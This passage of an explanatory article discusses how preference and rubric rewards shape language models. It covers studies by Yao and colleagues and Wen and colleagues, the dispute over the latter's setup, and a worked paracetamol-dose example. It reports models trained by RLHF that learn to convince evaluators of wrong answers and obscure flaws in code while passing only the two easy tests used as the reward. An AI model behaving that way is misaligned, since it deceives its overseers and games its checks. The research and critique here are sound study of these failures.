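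Nearly all of the 7-point gain came from two tasks. The share of correct answers rose from 14% to 30% for shortest paths and from 3% to 13% for biographies, but by a point or less for the puzzles and commonsense questions. Yao and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks leave more room for improvement than multiple choice, which has only a few wrong options.

More accurate preferences did not produce clearly better models. Preferences taken from the true measure, which are correct by definition, did no better than those taken from GPT-4o's scores for the pairs with the widest gaps. Pairs with wide gaps may be easier to learn from. But the training may also have helped in ways that had little to do with which answer was less wrong, such as getting the model used to the task's format. There was no run with randomly assigned preferences to test this.

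When correct answers are available, training on pairs that include them usually works better. Yao and colleagues trained the model on pairs of one right and one wrong answer for three of the tasks. In the better of two runs, the share of correct answers rose by 13 points on average, about twice the gain from any run on wrong answers alone. The shortest-path task was again the exception, with training on wrong answers alone doing slightly better (30% against 27%).

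### When two bad answers teach something good

Suppose a model asked for the daily limit of paracetamol says "eight" 20% of the time, "ten" 30% and "twelve" 50%. A rater who sees "ten" and "twelve" correctly prefers "ten". Training raises the weight of "ten" by 65%, cuts the weight of "twelve" by 63% and leaves "eight" alone. Once the three weights are rescaled to add up to 100%, the result is:

| Answer | Before training | After training |
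|---|---|---|
| Eight (correct) | 20% | 23% |
| Ten | 30% | 56% |
| Twelve | 50% | 21% |

The correct answer becomes slightly more likely, even though it never appeared in training, because it receives some of the probability taken from "twelve". The average error falls from 2.6 tablets to about 2.0. The model has improved by both of Yao and colleagues' measures, but it now usually recommends ten tablets, so a patient who follows its advice would still take too many.

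Shortest-path problems suit this kind of training because learning to make an answer less wrong can help a model find the right one. A model that learns to prefer a route of length 5 to one of length 6 may learn to keep looking for a shorter route, which it can do on any network. Learning to prefer ten tablets to twelve gives it no such general method and teaches it nothing about another drug, such as ibuprofen. Some errors, such as writing "daily" for "weekly", may also have no partly correct version for the model to prefer.

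What the model learns should depend on which flaws the two answers share:

- If both say twelve and one is better written, the difference between them is the writing. Training should improve the prose and leave the dose roughly where it was.
- If the preferred answer says twelve and the rejected one is correct but misspelt, training makes twelve more likely. The model learns the preferred answer's flaw.
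- If the preferred answer has a small error and the rejected one has a large error as well as the small one, training works against the large error.

The second case is the dangerous one, but it happens only when a rater misses the dose. In the first case nobody makes a mistake, yet training on ten thousand such pairs would leave the overdose in the model's answers and make those answers more pleasant to read. If raters also labeled both answers unsafe, a developer could drop the pair or add a correct answer to it.

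### Training a model to win approval

Wen and colleagues measured what happens when training rewards answers that people find convincing. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), described earlier, to train models on two tasks. The models had to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers, and they had to write programs.

Wen and colleagues used three different rewards, only one of which came from pairwise comparison, though reports of the study often speak of human preferences in general. In every case, people then judged the answers one at a time and said how confident they were that each was correct. The table gives the changes after training.

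| Task and source of the reward | Human approval | Evaluators' wrong verdicts | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: verdicts on single answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories: pairwise choices from Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became more convincing but barely more accurate, whether the reward came from pairwise choices, single verdicts or automatic tests, so the result can't be attributed to comparison. If anything, evaluators' overall error rate rose least with the reward based on choices, although their approval of wrong answers rose by nearly the same amount as with single verdicts.

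The programs show how training can turn visible flaws into hidden ones. Before training, many wrong programs contained lines that would obviously crash in unusual cases, and evaluators knew to look for them. After training, such lines were rarer, but the programs were harder to read, with fewer named parts and more tangled logic. Evaluators relied instead on running a few of their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) but still made more mistakes.

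### A dispute about the setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code for the story experiments and found that it cut each story so short that, for 86 to 88% of questions, the model no longer had the information needed to answer. The reward models did not see the story at all. Because the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, the model had little to learn except how to sound right.

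Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with Arena choices, but showed the story to both the model and its judge. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text accounts for most of the lost improvement, but something about the older model or the prompts also contributed to the original pattern.

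Their replication covered only one of the three rewards, and no people judged the results, so it doesn't show whether evaluators would still have been misled. For the programs, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut, but they did not rerun the training.

The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates real raters, who have no time to check a long article. The second point fairly describes many raters, but it does less to justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The paper had also presented its setup as ordinary practice.

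Whichever side is right, the dispute suggests that pairwise comparison does the most harm when good answers are scarce. When the model could hardly ever be correct, nearly every answer it could give was a guess, and the reward favoured the better-presented guess. But the same kind of reward, learned from pairwise choices, led the model towards correct answers when it could read the story.

### Rewarding a list of criteria

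Since 2025, researchers have increasingly proposed rubric scores as a remedy. A model judge grades each draft against the rubric, and the total becomes the reward. If the rubric includes the correct paracetamol limit, two drafts that give the limit as twelve both lose points, so training discourages that error.

As with any rubric, the weakness is what the list leaves out. For example, an answer might give the correct limit and interval in plain language, then add that it is fine to take a cold remedy at the same time. Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so this could cause an overdose, but a rubric that covers dose, interval and clarity gives the answer full marks. In ordinary grading that is one missed error, but in training a model produces thousands of drafts and moves towards those that score well. Errors on the list become rare, while the scoring does nothing to reduce the others.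 An unlisted error might even become more common if it makes the answer sound more helpful and the judge gives it credit for clarity.

Wen and colleagues' programming experiment comes close to testing this, because its reward was in effect a rubric with two items. Each problem had about 34 tests on average, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest. They chose that reward to imitate their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its code was clear enough for the evaluator to find the mistake.

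The researchers also trained a model that was rewarded only when it passed every test. Its true accuracy improved, and it misled evaluators much less often. A longer list helped a lot, at least where a computer could check each item without error. With a rubric for medical or legal answers, a judge must decide whether an answer meets each item, and a model judge can get that wrong, as in the Polish legal test.

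Yao and colleagues' results offer some evidence on how scores compare with choices, though each score was a single mark for correctness, given without a rubric. Scores did clearly better than choices only with the tenth of pairs whose scores were furthest apart, and training on choices gave the best calibration, meaning the model's confidence matched its accuracy most closely. In this experiment, scores helped mostly by showing which pairs were too close to learn from.

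A developer who trains on a rubric can look for failures the rubric misses by keeping some criteria out of training. If the score on the training criteria keeps rising while the score on the others stalls or falls, the model is learning only to satisfy the listed criteria. The full set of tests served as this check for the programs. For the paracetamol answer, a pharmacist could write a second list of criteria that includes the warning about cold remedies and is kept out of the reward.
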